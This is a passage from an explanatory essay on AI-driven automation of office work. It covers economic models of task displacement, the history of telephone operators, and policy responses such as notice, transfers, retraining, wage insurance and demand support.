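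A model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) helps show where the two sides disagree. In the model, experts divide tasks between machines and beginners. Suppose machines do six of ten tasks and beginners do the other four. A new technology then makes two of the machines' tasks obsolete and adds two new ones. The model assumes that beginners are more productive than machines at the new tasks, so beginners now do six of the ten. If machines were more productive at the new tasks, beginners would still do only four.

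In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a study of AI that could do everything people can, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine how long such an advantage could last. They assume machines gradually master more complex tasks. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people will always have work and wages may keep rising. But if the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually do all of it and wages collapse.

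One reply is that people could keep some jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and firms would use it where it was worth most. Restrepo explores this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, people may continue to do some work that is not essential to growth, but their wages come to depend on what it would cost to have computers do it, and those wages could be very low if computing became very cheap. Restrepo's work therefore supports both sides. New tasks can restore demand for labor as long as people are better at them, but having work does not guarantee a good wage once machines can do everything.

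The pessimists have the stronger argument about whether new office tasks will employ displaced clerks over the next few years. AI already does many kinds of office work, and the best historical evidence for new uses of labor covers only about a third of the switchboard jobs lost. But unless robots improve quickly, displaced clerks are more likely to find physical work than new office work, often at lower pay. Restaurants accounted for more than half of the jobs that replaced operators' jobs, and people are still needed to carry plates and bathe patients.

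### What the evidence means for policy

Governments and employers could respond with advance notice, transfers, retraining, wage insurance or measures to support demand. The evidence for these policies is uneven, and much of it shows that workers needed help without showing which kind of help worked.

Advance notice seems to do little by itself. About 45% of the long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had received written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in the chances of finding work between them and the displaced workers who had not. Employers that give notice may differ from those that do not, so the comparison is not a fair test. But telephone operators usually had some warning of a cutover too, and many older ones still stopped working. Notice might help students more, since they can choose different courses, but nobody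 has shown that girls did so before cutovers.

Transfers have a better record. Most offices that installed computers in the 1950s avoided layoffs by moving clerks to other departments. But the evidence has no comparison group, and those offices had other clerical work to offer. An employer that uses AI in every department may have nowhere to move people.

The historical evidence on retraining is thin. Some offices successfully trained older clerks as programmers, but nobody recorded how many others failed. In Sweden, which spent heavily on retraining, workers in declining occupations still lost earnings, though they might have lost more without it. Retraining helps only if it leads to a job employers are still filling.

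Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would have suited many operators, because those who kept working tended to move into lower-paid occupations. It would also suit the roughly half of today's displaced workers who earn less in their new full-time jobs. Operators had no such insurance, so their history shows that the loss it covers is real, but not how well it works. It would not help someone who cannot find a job.

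Governments also have to decide whom these programs should help. Manning and colleagues suggest using adaptive capacity to target support or simplify eligibility. Because their index relies on occupation averages, a worker's own age and savings would probably identify those at risk more accurately.

The most relevant historical evidence is that after cities switched to dial telephones, young women's employment fell where the Depression was worst and rose where it was mildest. Lower interest rates or more public spending during a slump could therefore help displaced clerks find work by raising demand. However, the evidence compares cities and does not test any policy, and some of the estimated effects are too large for the switch to dial alone to explain. Extra demand would also create fewer office jobs if firms could meet it by buying more computing power instead of hiring.
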